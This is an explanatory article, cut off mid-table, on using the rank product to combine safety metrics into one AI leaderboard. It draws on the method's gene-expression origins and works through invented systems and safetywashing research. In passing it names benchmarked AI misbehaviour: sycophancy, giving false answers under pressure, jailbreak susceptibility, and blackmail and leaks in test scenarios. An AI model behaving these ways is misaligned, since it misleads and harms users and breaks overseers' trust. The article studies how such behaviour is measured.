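# Merging many metrics into one ranking with the rank product: how the choice of metrics decides the winner, and what this means for safety rankings of AI systems

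## From many test results to one ranking: the rank product explained

The rank product merges several rankings of the same competitors into one. A competitor's rank product is its places on all the measures (first, second, third and so on) multiplied together, and the competitor with the lowest product wins. Biologists introduced the method in 2004 to find genes whose activity changes between experimental conditions. The Tokyo Olympics used the same calculation to award the climbing medals, multiplying each climber's places in speed, bouldering and lead climbing. An evaluator can order AI systems by safety in the same way, by multiplying each system's places on several tests.

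Safety testing produces more results than most people can keep track of. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weak points, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) and has separate reports on 78 model releases. Someone choosing a system for a clinic or a software firm has to make a decision from results that rarely all favor the same system, so there is demand for a single ranking. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) attributes the popularity of leaderboards, tables that list systems by performance, to the quick overview they give of the top performers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts used evidence on 37 indicators to give each of nine AI companies one overall grade. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial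 Analysis merges five evaluations into one safety score, which it hopes will help users choose a model.

### Why raw scores do not simply add up

The obvious way to combine many scores is to average them, and *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) describes the mean as practitioners' default. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, averages six tests of risky behavior to get its Risk Index, which runs from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. It presents the index in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back*.

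An average needs a common unit, and safety results often lack one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, that is, to get past its safeguards with specially built prompts. Two of four leading models broke for under $300 each. Gray Swan's safeguard benchmarks instead give the percentage chance that a single attempt succeeds. Adding a $300 cost to a 6% chance of a break gives 306, which measures nothing. The two numbers also run in opposite directions, since a safer model has a higher cost and a lower chance of a break.

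*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy table to show how adding scores can go wrong. The table has three systems, X, Y and Z, and six tasks, and lower scores are better. On five of the tasks, every score lies between 0 and 5. On the other, X scores 10, Y scores 13 and Z scores 15. The sums are 16.72 for X, 19.61 for Y and 20.23 for Z, so X wins. Without that task, the sums are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, which puts Z first and X last. That one task determined the whole order because its scores were larger and further apart than the rest.

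Putting every test on a scale from 0 to 1 helps, but tests with more widely spread scores still have more influence on the average. HELM Safety, a suite of five tests from Stanford University, uses such a scale, and the Future of Life Institute's report gives its results for eight models as of May 2026. Scores run from 0.81 to 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, and from 0.14 to 1.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The BBQ range excludes a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the model's published average evidently also leaves out. BBQ can therefore move a plain average more than four times as far as SimpleSafetyTests can, although nobody decided to give bias that much more weight. For a measure with no upper limit, such as the cost of an attack, it is also unclear what value should count as 1.

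### Metric, rank and rank product

Ranks avoid the trouble with units because they depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score on a metric by a thousand changes no rank. A *system* is one AI model or product in the ranking. A *metric* is one number that the evaluator measures for every system, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses, and the *metric set* is the list of metrics that enter the ranking. A system's *rank* on a metric is its place when the evaluator sorts all the systems from best to worst, with 1 for the best. The evaluator sorts costs of attack from high to low and chances of a break from low to high, so rank 1 means the same thing on both.

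With k metrics, and with r1 for a system's rank on the first metric, r2 for its rank on the second and so on, the *rank product* is

RP = r1 × r2 × ... × rk

and the system with the lowest RP comes first. Heskes, Eisinga and Breitling (2014), in *A fast algorithm for determining bounds and accurate approximate p-values*, use this product for genes, with repeated experiments where a leaderboard has metrics. *Meta-analysis methods for combining multiple expression profiles* also has the plain product, beside a version that adds the ranks. Other authors take the k-th root:

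(r1 × r2 × ... × rk)^(1/k)

This is the geometric mean of the ranks. A larger product always has a larger root, so both versions put the systems in the same order, and either can be used for convenience. The plain product is easier to work out by hand, but it gets large quickly. With five systems and six metrics, it ranges from 1, for a system that is first on every metric, to 5^6 = 15,625, for one that is last on every metric. The root ranges from 1 to 5 and can be read as a kind of average rank.

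In the toy table, X has the ranks 3, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 3, with a product of 54. Y's product is 48 and Z's is 18. Z therefore comes first and X last, the reverse of the order by summed scores. (Colombo and colleagues add the ranks instead of multiplying them, and on this table they get the same order.)

Ranks hide the size of the gaps between scores. GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came last of the eight models on two of the HELM Safety tests. On SimpleSafetyTests it scored 0.81, and the next lowest score was 0.91. On XSTest, which tests models on borderline requests that they may refuse too strictly, it scored 0.46, and the next lowest score was 0.75. Both results become rank 8. A lead of a tenth of a percentage point is also worth one place, the same as a lead of thirty points.

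### Five invented systems

The following example compares five invented AI systems, A to E, on six metrics. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy to check. Most of the metrics have real counterparts.

| Metric | What it measures | A real test of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Jailbreak resistance | HarmBench |
| M2 | Refusal of harmful requests | SimpleSafetyTests |
| M3 | Compliance with harmless requests | XSTest |
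| M4 | Honesty under pressure | MASK |
| M5 | Unbiased answers | BBQ |
| M6 | Science knowledge | any science exam for AI models |

Four of the real tests belong to HELM Safety, whose makers picked each one for a distinct kind of risk (Stanford CRFM, *HELM Safety*, 2024). MASK, one of the six tests in the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, measures how readily a model gives deliberately false answers under pressure.

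M2 and M3 should be read together, because a system that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing harmful ones and still be useless. Artificial Analysis gives this reason for averaging the refusal rate on harmful tasks with the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Scale Labs reports one score for harmful answers and another for over-refusal, the share of 500 harmless prompts that a model refuses. The invented table also gives each measure its own column.

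Unlike the other metrics, M6 is a *capability metric*, which measures what a system can do. A system that knows a lot of chemistry can behave safely or dangerously. The example includes M6 partly because it is debatable whether such a metric belongs in a safety ranking.

These are the ranks, with the products and their sixth roots:

| System | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | Rank product | Sixth root | Place |
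|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 75 | 2.05 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 96 | 2.14 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 288 | 2.57 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 720 | 2.99 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2000 | 3.55 | 5 |

A ranks first on M1, M2 and M6, fifth on M3 and M4, and third on M5, so its product is 1 × 1 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 75. B ranks second on M1 through M5 and third on M6, so its product is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96. A wins by a fairly small margin because its product is lower.

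A and B split the metrics evenly, with A ahead on M1, M2 and M6 and B ahead on M3, M4 and M5. Because the ranks are multiplied, the result depends on the ratio between the two systems' ranks on each metric. A ranks first to B's second on M1 and M2, which gives A a factor of 2 each time, and first to B's third on M6, which gives it a factor of 3, for a total of 12. B ranks second to A's fifth on M3 and M4, which gives B a factor of 2.5 each time, and second to A's third on M5, which gives it a factor of 1.5, for a total of about 9.4. A comes first because its total is larger. The largest single factor on either side is the 3 from M6, science knowledge.

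A also ranks last of the five systems on two metrics. It refuses harmless requests most often and gives way most easily when pressed to say something false. B ranks third or better on every metric but comes second overall.

Real models can have profiles as lopsided as A's. Of the eight models in the HELM Safety results, GLM 5.1 had the best BBQ score, a perfect 1.00, and the worst XSTest score. It came sixth by average score.

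### How far two metrics disagree

A's mixed row reflects a conflict between the columns, and there is a standard way to put a number on that. *Kendall's tau*, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, measures the agreement between two rankings of the same systems. Take every possible pair of systems. If both rankings put the same member of the pair ahead, the pair is concordant; if they disagree, it is discordant. When there are no ties,

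tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A tau near 0 means one order is of little use for predicting the other.

Five systems make ten pairs. M1 and M2 order only C and D differently, so nine pairs are concordant, one is discordant, and tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Jailbreak resistance and refusal of harmful requests therefore order the invented systems in almost the same way. M2 and M3 order only two pairs the same way, B against C and B against D, so tau is (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6. The systems that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

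These two figures already cast some doubt on A's victory. M1 and M2 measure nearly the same thing, and A comes first on both, so the table may well be counting a single strength twice. An evaluator could reasonably have used only one of them, left out science knowledge, or added a second test of over-refusal. If the winner changes with choices like these, the leaderboard reflects the evaluator's choices as much as it reflects the systems.

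Even if A won under every metric set anyone proposed, that would not show that it is safe, or that it is the safest system for a particular use. A rank only compares a system with the others in the table, so the best of five poor systems still gets a 1. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the top company, Anthropic, earned a C+. Which system is safest also depends on the use. Suppose a clinic wants a system to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Most of those questions are harmless, and some patients will push for the answer they would like to hear. The winner of the table is the worst system in it on the two metrics that matter most to that clinic.

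## The original gene-expression test and what changes on a leaderboard

One of the five systems in the invented table would have had the lowest rank product even if all the ranks had been assigned at random, so A's first place, with a product of 75, might be due to chance. Biologists had the same worry about genes, so the rank product came with a statistical test that calculates how often random orderings would give a product as low as the real one. The test works well for genes. An evaluator can do the same calculation for A, but the result means much less because AI systems and safety metrics violate most of the test's assumptions.

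### Finding genes that respond every time

Rainer Breitling and three colleagues published the rank product in 2004 to analyze data from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A biologist might treat some samples with a hormone, leave others untreated, and look for the genes whose activity changed. A chip may carry more than 50,000 gene probes, but cost or a shortage of tissue often limits the biologist to a few samples, and the measurements are noisy (Jeffery, Higgins and Culhane, 2006, *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists*). With so many genes, some will seem to change a lot in any single experiment by chance.

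A gene is unlikely to rank high by chance every time, though. If the order of n genes is random in each experiment, a given gene has a 1/n chance of coming first in one experiment and a 1/n^k chance of coming first in all k repeats. With 500 genes and three repeats, that is 1 in 125 million. The rank product extends this reasoning to genes that come near the top each time without always being first.

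The free software package RankProd runs the test. Hong, Del Carratore and colleagues (2026), in *Bioconductor RankProd Package Vignette*, demonstrate it on 500 genes of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that two laboratories treated with a plant hormone. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each repeat, divide each gene's activity in the treated plants by its activity in the untreated ones. This ratio is the *fold change*. Sort the genes by fold change, largest first, to get their ranks.
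2. Multiply each gene's ranks across the repeats.
3. Compare the products with those from random orderings. The chance that a gene would get a product at least as low as its real one in a random ordering is its *p-value*.
4. Decide how many genes to accept by estimating what share of them would be false finds.

The fourth step estimates how many of the selected genes are false positives. In the first laboratory's data, the gene in twelfth place had a p-value of 0.00117. If 500 genes were in random order, an average of 500 × 0.00117 = 0.59 would rank that well. A biologist who accepts the top twelve should therefore expect about 0.59 of them, or 4.9%, to be false. With a limit of 5%, the list stops there. To find genes that the hormone made less active, the software sorts from the other end and repeats the procedure, which gives another seven.

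Jeffery and colleagues tested how useful such lists are. They used ten methods, including the rank product, to pick genes from nine data sets, most of them from cancer patients. They then used each method's genes to train programs to tell two groups of patients apart, and tested the programs on patients they had held back. With only five samples per group, the rank product did best overall, although it came first in just two of the nine data sets. When half of all the samples were available for training, most of the other methods beat it. The equivalent test for a safety leaderboard would compare its order with how the systems later behaved in use.

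### How surprising is a product of 75?

The random orderings in the third step represent a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that there is no effect to find. For a gene, this means the treatment does not affect it, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n in each repeat, whatever its ranks in the others. For an AI system, the same assumption means it is equally likely to have any rank on each metric.

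The simplest way to get a p-value is permutation: shuffle every list, recompute the products, do this many times and count how often a random product is as low as the real one. Hong and Wittner (2010), in *Bioconductor RankProd Package Vignette*, an earlier edition of the manual, give 100 shuffles as the default. *Changes in transcriptome of native nasal epithelium expressing F508del-CFTR*, a study of gene activity in the nose, uses 1,000. Permutation is bad at measuring rare events. For the five genes that the hormone stimulated most clearly, the 2010 software prints a p-value of 0, where the current version gives values from about 1 in 10 million to 5 in a million. (Both versions end up selecting the same 12 and 7 genes.)

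Counting avoids the problem. Under the null hypothesis every possible list of ranks is equally likely, so the exact p-value is the number of lists with a low enough product, divided by the number of all lists, n^k. Heskes and colleagues write G_k(ρ) for the number of lists of k ranks whose product is at most ρ, and build it up one repeat at a time:

G_k(ρ) = G_(k−1)(ρ/1) + G_(k−1)(ρ/2) + ... + G_(k−1)(ρ/n)

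In shorter notation, this is G_k(ρ) = Σ G_(k−1)(ρ/r), with r running from 1 to n, because if one of the ranks is r, the others must multiply to at most ρ/r. The recursion starts from G_0(ρ), which is 1 if ρ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

For A, n is 5, k is 6 and ρ is 75. The last step of the recursion is

G_6(75) = G_5(75) + G_5(37.5) + G_5(25) + G_5(18.75) + G_5(15)
= 1,097 + 577 + 396 + 256 + 181 = 2,507

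There are 5^6 = 15,625 possible lists, so the p-value is 2,507 / 15,625 = 0.16. A system with random ranks would do at least as well as A about one time in six. B's product of 96 has a p-value of 0.21.

Even 0.16 overstates the evidence for A, because it applies to a system chosen before the evaluator saw the results, and A was singled out only because it came first. A should instead be compared with the winner of a random table. If the five products were independent, at least one of them would be 75 or lower with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 = 0.58. The actual probability is slightly higher, because a system with a bad rank on a metric leaves the good ranks to the others, but it cannot exceed 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. A random table would therefore produce a winner at least as good as A more than half the time.

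### The shortcuts, and why one of them fails for small products

Exact counting is slow when there are thousands of genes and the product is large. James Koziol proposed a quick approximation in 2010. Divide each rank by n + 1 to get a number between 0 and 1, and pretend that this number could fall anywhere in that range with equal probability. Multiply the k numbers and call minus the natural logarithm of the result x. Under the null hypothesis x then follows a gamma distribution, a standard curve with a known formula, and the p-value is

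e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + ... + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Hong and Wittner define the rank product itself with ranks divided by n. On that scale, x for A is −ln(75/15,625) = 5.34, which gives a p-value of 0.56. On Koziol's scale, x is 6.43 and the p-value is 0.38. Both are far from the exact 0.16. With thousands of genes it hardly matters whether one divides by n or by n + 1, but with five systems it does:

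| Result | Rank product | Exact p-value | Gamma, r/n | Gamma, r/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First on all six metrics | 1 | 0.00006 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| System A | 75 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| System B | 96 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| System E | 2000 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The approximation is fairly good for E but very poor for a system that comes first on every metric. Six firsts is the only list of six ranks with a product of 1. If ranks could take any value, a rank of 0.5 on one metric would offset a 2 on another, and many lists would have a product of 1 or less. The gamma formula includes these impossible lists, which make up a large share of the total when the product is small and a much smaller share when it is large.

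Biologists care about small products, so the error makes them miss real findings. Heskes and colleagues reanalyzed data on 9,047 genes from four studies of aging. The gene with the lowest product, GPR56, has an exact p-value of 2.6 × 10^−10, and the gamma formula gives a value twenty times larger. Using exact p-values and a strict cutoff, they found 25 genes that become more active with age and 42 that become less active, but only 21 and 30 using the gamma formula with the same cutoff.

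Rob Eisinga worked out the exact distribution with Breitling and Tom Heskes in 2013, but the calculation took about two hours for the gene in 25th place on the aging list. A year later the three found a faster method. Because G_(k−1)(ρ/r) never increases as r rises, they could bound its sum using the area under its curve from r = 1 to r = n. Adding the first term of the sum to this area gives an upper bound, and adding the last term gives a lower one. (For products smaller than n, the area stops at r = ρ.) Heskes and colleagues found a formula for the area, so a computer can calculate the bounds in a few milliseconds. For GPR56 the bounds are 1.9 × 10^−10 and 3.9 × 10^−10, and their geometric mean, 2.7 × 10^−10, is very close to the exact value. Del Carratore, Jankevics and colleagues adopted this method for the software in *RankProd 2.0*. With 1,000 genes and ten repeats, the analysis ran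 about 500 times faster than with 10,000 shuffles.

A leaderboard doesn't need these shortcuts. A computer can check 15,625 lists instantly, and the bounds are worst when there are few competitors and many metrics.

### Where AI systems differ from genes

A's p-value is therefore easy to calculate correctly, but it is hard to say what it could be evidence of. The gene test makes sense because its columns are repeats of one experiment. Each repeat is another noisy measurement of whether the hormone affects this gene, so a low product is evidence about that effect. Jailbreak resistance and compliance with harmless requests are different behaviors, so A's fifth place on M3 is not a noisy measurement of whatever earned it first place on M1. There is no single fact about A that all six columns measure.

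Hong and colleagues show what can happen when the columns disagree. They looked for genes that became more active in one laboratory and less active in the other, which should not exist if the two experiments agree. They ranked the first laboratory's genes from the largest increase and the second's from the largest decrease, so that such a gene would be near the top of both lists. The rank product selected six genes at the 5% limit. One of them ranked between 1st and 4th in all nine comparisons from the first laboratory, but between 453rd and 496th out of 500 in all four from the second, which means the hormone had stimulated it in both. Its very high ranks in the first laboratory had outweighed its very low ranks in the second. Adding the ranks instead of multiplying them selected no genes. Hong and colleagues reject the rank product's selections and recommend the sum when consistency matters.

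A wins the leaderboard with the same kind of profile, three first places and two last places. A biologist who saw that profile in repeats of one experiment would suspect that something had gone wrong.

The test also assumes that the repeats are independent, but safety metrics often overlap. Suppose the evaluator adds four more tests of jailbreak resistance, all of which order the systems exactly as M1 does. A is first on each, so its product stays at 75. But with ten metrics there are 9,765,625 possible lists of ranks, and only 26,753 of them have a product of 75 or less, so the p-value drops from 0.16 to 0.003. Most fields would count that as strong evidence, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about A.

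The number of competitors also changes. RankProd assumes that only a minority of genes respond, so the rest can serve as a background of random ranks. Heskes and colleagues point out that if every gene changes by the same amount, the order is random again and the test finds nothing. Biologists can tolerate this loss, and it even helps guard against false positives. A leaderboard has no such background, because all five systems matter. If a new training method made all of them much safer by the same amount, every rank and p-value would stay the same.

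Unequal noise causes trouble in both settings. According to Heskes and colleagues, the method's main weakness is that some genes, especially those with low activity, give more variable readings than others. Biologists can usually correct for this before ranking. On a leaderboard, an erratic AI system may get both very good and very bad ranks, and multiplying ranks favors that mixture. Ranks of 1 and 5 give a product of 5, which is better than the 9 from two ranks of 3.

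Finally, biologists and leaderboard readers use the results differently. Biologists treat the gene list as a shortlist, because a laboratory can usually follow up only a few candidates. It makes little difference whether a gene is third or fourth, and the follow-up experiments will rule out most of the false finds. On a leaderboard, the order itself is the published result, and the difference between first and second may decide which system a clinic buys.

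The lower half of a published order deserves extra suspicion. Koziol (2016), in *A cautionary note on the rank product statistic*, found that the method is less likely to detect genes with raised activity than genes with lowered activity. The product is generally more sensitive at the end where the ranks start from 1, because going from 1 to 2 doubles it, while going from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. RankProd handles this by ranking the genes once from each end, but a leaderboard normally ranks only from the best end. If the evaluator of the invented systems gave rank 1 to the worst system on each metric and put the system with the highest product first, the order would be B, C, A, D, E, and A would drop to third place with the same results.

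### What carries over

The rank product can combine leaderboard metrics with different units because it uses only their ranks. The same property helps biologists. The two *Arabidopsis* laboratories produced readings that nobody could compare directly, but their ranks could go into one analysis. Adding the second laboratory raised the number of selected genes from 12 to 17 in one direction and from 7 to 9 in the other.

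The rank product is also robust to outlying scores on a leaderboard, because a single extreme result can at worst put a system last on one metric. This robustness does not necessarily extend to unusual ranks, and the two editions of the manual contradict each other about them. Hong and Wittner called the average rank slightly more sensitive to outliers than the rank product, while the 2026 edition calls it slightly less sensitive. Both editions agree that the average rewards consistency more, and the gene with ranks near 1 and near 500 supports the 2026 wording.

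On a leaderboard, a low p-value shows at most that a system's ranks are better than random ranks would be. It is not evidence of overall quality, or even that the winner is better than the runner-up, which is what most readers want to know. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) discusses a test that comes closer to this question. It checks whether the rank sums of two programs differ by more than chance would explain, and researchers use it to compare machine-learning programs across several data sets. For five systems, six metrics and all ten possible pairs, the usual approximation requires a difference of about 2.81 × √30 = 15.4. The largest difference between any two of the invented systems is 11, so the test does not distinguish even the best from the worst.

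This test also needs independent data sets, and Eisinga and colleagues explicitly set aside another problem, the nonrandom choice of data sets, which tends to make such statistics invalid. This problem applies fully to safety leaderboards. The evaluator of the invented systems picked six metrics because they seemed important, rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool of safety tests. The calculation behind A's 0.16 takes that choice as given, so a p-value cannot be used to judge whether the choice was good.

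## Choosing and preparing the metrics for a safety ranking

Before ranking systems, the evaluator has to decide which behaviors count as safety, whether a high or low score is better on each metric, and whether to include science knowledge. The evaluator also needs rules for dividing weight between tests that measure nearly the same thing and for ranking close, tied or missing scores. For the five invented systems, a reasonable change to any one of these decisions can put B ahead of A.

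### What counts as safety

Refusal of plainly harmful requests is the least controversial candidate metric. Stanford CRFM included SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 such requests, in HELM Safety as a lower bound. A system that fails this test has an obvious problem, but passing doesn't show that it will keep refusing when a user tries harder.

Jailbreak resistance measures how well a model holds up against users who try to get around its safeguards, and it can rank models differently than plain harmful requests do. Stanford CRFM ran nine models on HarmBench's harmful requests as written, and again with text added by an automated attack method. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, but the drop varied by model. GPT-4 Turbo fell from third place to sixth, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models rose from sixth to third. Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.61.

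Neither kind of test covers honesty. A system can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still tell a patient that a missed dose doesn't matter, because that is what the patient wants to hear. Bias can harm people who never use the system, such as job applicants whose résumés it sorts. Over-refusal is on the list mainly because a system that refused everything would otherwise score very well.

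Dangerous capability, such as knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen, is the most disputed candidate metric. The argument for counting it is that when safeguards fail, the harm depends on what the system can do. The argument against is that it measures what a system knows rather than how it behaves, and a vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge.

These goals can conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness, and it notes that no framework exists for navigating such trade-offs. Leaderboard makers have accordingly chosen quite different lists:

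| Leaderboard | What it ranks | What goes in | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Models | Five tests: BBQ, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench, XSTest, AnthropicRedTeam | Mean score, 0 to 1 |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | Models | Six tests of high-risk behavior, including MASK and refusals on virology questions | Mean score, 0 to 100, lower is safer |
| AILuminate | AI systems | Answers to prompts on twelve kinds of hazard | A grade from Poor to Excellent |
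| AI Safety Index | Companies | 37 indicators in six domains | Grades from experts |

None of the four uses the rank product. (The AILuminate row describes the first version, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024.)

The makers' reasons explain much of the difference. Stanford CRFM wanted a common standard, because a survey had found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and by March 2024 evaluators had used only 12 of them on leading models. It started from six risks that appear in developers' usage policies, among them violence, fraud and deception, and looked for tests of each. Deception here means helping a user deceive someone, for example by writing an email that will get a named person to click a link, as one HarmBench prompt requests. None of the five tests measures whether the model itself is honest.

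The Center for AI Safety wanted to compare leading models directly on the same tests. It keeps capability out of the Risk Index and ranks it on two separate leaderboards, one for text and one for vision. Each leaderboard uses five benchmarks, according to the center's *AISN #66*.

The Future of Life Institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies, so its index also grades areas such as governance and information sharing, and test results are only a small part of it. In its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the safety benchmarks under "current harms" came from four sources, including HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety, so a flaw in either could carry over into the index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the index as more useful for judging vendors than for ranking products, but a clinic choosing a system needs a product ranking.

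### Which end of a metric is best

More refusal is better on M2 and worse on M3. If a single refusal rate covers a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the best value lies somewhere in the middle, so neither the highest nor the lowest rate should rank first. An evaluator can split such a metric in two, as the invented table does, or rank the systems by their distance from the best value.

A useful check is to work out what score a system would get by giving the same answer every time. In a benchmark named R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A share π = 0.527 of the records are unsafe, so labeling everything unsafe gives a recall of 1, a precision of π and

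F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 0.690

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that labeling every record unsafe beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which can at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Labeling every record safe instead gives a perfect score on specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. Both tricks score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

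Real models can also score well by doing nothing. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* (Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models on tests that included using software tools. One part of the tool test mostly rewards a model for not using irrelevant tools. Minerva-7B had the best score on that part, 99.9%, but scored 0% on every part that required it to use a tool.

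Whether a high or low value is better can also depend on the purpose. *PhysicsBench*, a leaderboard for AI models in engineering design by Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026), includes a measure of how different two images look. A low value is better when the goal is to copy an image accurately. *PhysicsBench* compares a model's designs with one another and counts a high value as better, because it indicates variety.

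For M6, science knowledge, both directions have a case. An evaluator who worries about weapons might give rank 1 to the system that knows least. With n systems, reversing a metric turns each rank r into n + 1 − r:

| System | M6, more is better | M6, less is better | Product, more is better | Product, less is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 75 | 375 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 96 | 96 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 288 | 576 |
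| D | 5 | 1 | 720 | 144 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 2000 | 1000 |

The order changes from A, B, C, D, E to B, D, A, C, E. D rises from fourth place to second because it has the lowest science score.

A capability metric reversed so that lower scores count as safer rewards ignorance of every kind. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) studied a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, scored so that knowing less was safer. The resulting ranking was close to the reverse of a general capability ranking. The Center for AI Safety's virology test avoids this problem by scoring refusals of dangerous questions. More refusals are clearly better, but the score does not measure what an attacker could get after a jailbreak.

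When ranks are multiplied, a good rank for lacking dangerous knowledge can also make up for a bad rank on jailbreak resistance. It is better to report dangerous capability separately from the rank product and use it to decide how strong a system's safeguards need to be.

### Whether capability metrics belong

M6 could also stay in its original direction. A system that doesn't know which medicines interact can hurt a patient without anyone misusing it, so for a clinic, knowledge is part of safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, but add that these systems could do more harm if people misuse them.

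Capability can dominate a safety ranking even when it isn't one of the metrics. To measure how far this had happened by 2024, Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then oriented every safety test so that a higher score meant safer, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between its scores and the capability scores. Like Kendall's tau, this correlation runs from 1 to −1, but it is based on the squared differences between ranks.

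| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Finding the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text leaves it open | Not falling back on a stereotype | −0.37 |
| HarmBench, with three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing under attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
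| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They call the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress *safetywashing*.

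A test's name is a poor guide to which group it belongs in. Both halves of BBQ are called bias tests, but their correlations have opposite signs. HELM Safety's main BBQ metric is the share of correct answers, so the score may partly reflect reading ability. The group can also depend on the formula used. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two common ways. One measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy, while the other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 because it also rewards correct answers.

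These results are for older models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. Wang and colleagues studied up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using tests for AI agents, and measured capability with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They confirmed that the choice of formula matters. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity.

A safety metric's correlation with capability can depend on which models are tested. Specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models. Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios had a correlation of −0.44 with capability on 21 models and −0.16 on 40. Adding newer models raised the correlation for jailbreak resistance from 0.08 to 0.34, whereas Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations with older models and other attacks. The changes from −0.44 to −0.16 and from 0.08 to 0.34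 are within the margin of error, so they are not good evidence that newer models differ, but they are a good reason to recalculate a benchmark's capability correlation for the systems in the table instead of copying it from an old study.

In the invented table, M6 has a correlation of 0.8 with jailbreak resistance and 0.5 with refusal of harmful requests. This is weak evidence of a link, because two random rankings of five systems have a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in 15. If the link is real, though, including M6 partly double-counts the strength that put A first on M1 and M2.

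Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores, did best of 18 models on this test. Its good result may come from refusals, incompetence or both.

One remedy is to adjust each safety score for capability and rank what remains. That helps researchers judge whether a new training method improved safety by more than capability alone would predict. It is less useful to a clinic, which is affected by the system's actual behavior. For most safety rankings, the best solution seems to be the Center for AI Safety's, which is to leave general capability out of the ranking and publish it alongside. This puts B first among the invented systems.

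### Metrics that measure the same thing

When every metric has equal weight, a behavior has more influence on the ranking the more tests of it there are. If m tests order the systems identically, a system's rank r on them enters the product as r^m. The four extra copies of M1 that cut A's p-value to 0.003 would also raise B's product from 96 to 96 × 2^4 = 1,536, making A's narrow win a wide one. On HELM Safety, three of the five tests (SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam) score how harmless a model's answers to harmful prompts are, so this one *metric family* makes up three fifths of the average.

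Nested averaging limits each family to one vote. Sassella and colleagues ranked their models on every measurement, averaged the ranks within each benchmark, and then averaged the benchmark results. MMLU supplied five measurements and the tool-use benchmark only one, but both ended up with the same influence. (They still caution that the order depends heavily on which datasets go in.)

The equivalent for a rank product is to take the geometric mean of the ranks within each family and multiply the results. If M1 and M2 form one family, and each of the other metrics stands alone, the products are:

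| System | M1 and M2 together | M3 × M4 × M5 × M6 | Product | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
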